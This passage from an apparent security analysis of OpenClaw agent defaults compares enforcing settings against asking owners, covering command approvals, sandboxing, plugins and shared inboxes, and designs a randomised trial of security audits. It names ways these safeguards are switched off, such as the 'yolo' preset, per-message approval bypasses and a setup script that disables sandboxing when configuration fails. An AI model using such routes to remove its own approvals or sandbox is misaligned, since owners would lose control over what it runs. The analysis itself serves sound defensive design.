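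Tightening an existing rule can also undo work owners have already done. OpenClaw now limits a permanent command approval to the folder where the owner gave it. According to OpenClaw, approvals saved before the August 2026 release lack this limit, so they stop working after the upgrade and owners have to approve the commands again. The new rule is safer, but it brings back the repeated prompts that people tend to accept without reading.

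Someone then has to help the people who are locked out. Herley estimated that a bank spends $10 each time an employee helps a customer reset a password. If a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed that help, the bank would spend $48 million, compared with about $60 million a year for all phishing losses in the United States. In an open-source project, this help mostly takes up volunteers' time, which they could have spent fixing flaws.

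Tutorials make the problem worse because thousands of readers can copy one author's workaround. If the share of owners who override a rule rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the 63 per cent in the calculation falls to 42. Tutorials can also be wrong. Wu Long reports that community guides recommended a `--trust` option that did not exist.

Developers can limit this damage by making overrides narrow and short-lived. In OpenClaw, an owner can begin a message with an instruction to run commands without approval. The instruction applies only to that message, so a reader who copies it from a tutorial takes the risk once. OpenClaw also has a one-line command, `openclaw exec-policy preset yolo`, that removes the approval prompts until somebody restores them, and someone who runs it may forget that the prompts are off.

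### Six settings compared

Enforcement works best when the software can identify the safe value and few users have a good reason to choose another. The table applies these two criteria to six settings.

| Setting | Can software identify the safe value? | What enforcement would break | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication on public bindings | Yes | Scripts that start the gateway without a secret | Enforcement |
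| File permissions | Almost always | Backup programs or other accounts that read the files | Enforcement, by automatic repair |
| Sandboxing | Only for some combinations of settings | Tasks that need the owner's files, and machines that cannot run a sandbox | Wizard question |
| Command approval | No | Unattended jobs and quick routine work | Wizard question |
| Plugin trust | Only for releases known to be harmful or altered | Useful plugins that run other programs | Enforcement for known threats, a question at installation for the rest |
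| Shared inboxes | Partly | One person's continuous conversation across several apps | Audit when a new sender appears |

OpenClaw already enforces authentication. The developers could also prevent short tokens by having OpenClaw generate the secret. A few owners have a reverse proxy check visitors' identities instead, and enforcement does not have to block this setup because OpenClaw has a separate authentication mode for it.

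File permissions are the easiest case. OpenClaw's `--fix` option can already restrict the files to the owner's account, so the gateway could do the same whenever it starts and tell the owner what it changed. The gateway has little reason to refuse to start when it can quickly correct the fault itself. The exception is a state folder inside Dropbox or a similar service. According to OpenClaw, the audit warns about this but cannot repair it, presumably because someone has to decide where the folder should go.

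Sandboxing is harder to enforce because a stricter setting removes abilities owners want, and some computers lack the software it needs. The Docker instructions for openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, describe a setup script that switches sandboxing off if it cannot finish configuring it. This keeps the agent working, but an owner who asked for a sandbox could end up without one. Refusing to continue would be safer but would leave some people without an agent.

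A wizard question would also have to be clearer than the setting. Besides "off" and "all", OpenClaw has a mode called `non-main`, which puts every conversation except the main one in the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* calls this a common surprise for people who use groups and channels. The wizard could instead ask whether the agent may change files on this computer, and whether it may still do so when other people are talking to it. Software can recognise one dangerous combination without asking the owner, namely a group that is open to strangers and lets its members run commands outside a sandbox. Developers could refuse that combination and leave the rest to the owner.

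OpenClaw and KiloClaw are built on the same code but have opposite defaults for command approval. OpenClaw lets the agent run every command. KiloClaw, which stores its approval settings in OpenClaw's format, blocks all commands on the host until the owner lists the permitted ones, according to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*. Software could not detect either default as a mistake, because an owner who writes programs with the agent all day needs a different setting from one who only asks it about the weather.

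OpenClaw has a `cautious` preset that allows listed commands, asks for approval to run others, and refuses those if it cannot reach anyone. A wizard could offer this as one of two or three choices, with a warning that overnight jobs may stop. Developers should not present it as protection against other users, though, because OpenClaw describes approvals as a safeguard for the operator's intent, not a barrier between people who distrust each other.

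The software can detect when the registry has blocked a plugin release or when an installed package no longer matches the recorded version, but it cannot reliably predict what unfamiliar code will do. Blocking plugins in those two cases would stop few legitimate ones. For the rest, the best time to ask the owner is at installation, because the owner still remembers where the plugin came from and does not yet depend on it.

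The risk from shared inboxes often appears only after setup. By default, all direct messages to an OpenClaw agent go into one conversation, so the agent may repeat to one person what another told it in private. In July 2026 the quick setup kept different people's conversations separate, but by September, according to OpenClaw, setup left this option unset, so the shared conversation applied. The default suits an owner who starts a task on WhatsApp and continues it on Telegram.

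The software can detect that several accounts are sending messages, but not whether they all belong to one person. A setup wizard cannot determine this either, because a second person may start sending messages months later. The audit already recommends separate conversations when it detects several senders. It would be more useful if it ran as soon as the owner approved a new sender and prompted the owner to confirm whether the sender was a different person. Separate conversations do not protect hostile users from each other, and OpenClaw advises running a separate gateway for each of them.

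### A trial that would measure an audit's effect

A randomised trial could replace most of the assumptions in these calculations with data. OpenClaw's telemetry could not currently support one, so the developers would have to ask owners for permission to record audit results under a random study number. They should randomise by owner rather than by machine, since one administrator may manage dozens of agents in the same way.

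The trial could vary two things independently:

| | Owner has to run the audit | Audit runs automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Finding with written advice | Group 1, close to current practice | Group 2 |
| Finding with a prepared repair to approve | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of running the audit automatically, and comparing the rows would show the effect of preparing the repair. Facebook could not separate effects like these when it moved Infer's findings into code review.

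In every group, the software would silently run the same checks at the start, after two weeks and after six months. OpenClaw's finding identifiers would make the results easy to compare. The main outcome would be the share of installations in which a fault present at the start was gone after six months. The researchers would need to count every owner assigned to a group, including those who never opened a report, and treat suppressed findings as unrepaired. They should report uninstalled agents separately, since removing an agent ends the risk but is not a repair.

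The researchers should tell all owners at once about any fault that lets strangers operate their agents, because it would be wrong to watch silently. They should randomise only less urgent faults, such as a short token on a home network or a state folder in a synchronised directory. Owners in Group 1 could still run the audit whenever they liked, so the trial would not withhold anything they have now.

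To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between repair rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a comparison needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

faulty installations on each side. For an increase from 10 to 15 per cent, *n* is about 680. Each comparison uses all four groups, so the trial would need about 1,400 faulty installations in total. If one participant in five had the fault, that would mean recruiting around 7,000. Measuring how the two changes interact would take considerably more.

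The software could also record whether the check ran, whether the owner opened the finding and whether they started a repair, to show where owners dropped out. Understanding is harder to measure, because asking about the finding may prompt someone to fix it. Asking only a random fifth of the owners would show how large that effect is. The researchers should record how long repairs took and how often they broke something, since Herley's test requires the drawbacks as well as the benefits. They should decide how much weight to give each fault before seeing any results, so that ten trivial repairs do not outweigh one serious failure.

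Developers could test enforcement in a similar way by releasing a new rule to a random half of the participants a few weeks before the other half. They could then count the setups made safe, the overrides and the people locked out. Owners who volunteer for any of these trials are probably more careful and more likely to update than other owners, so the repair rates would be a rough upper limit for owners in general.
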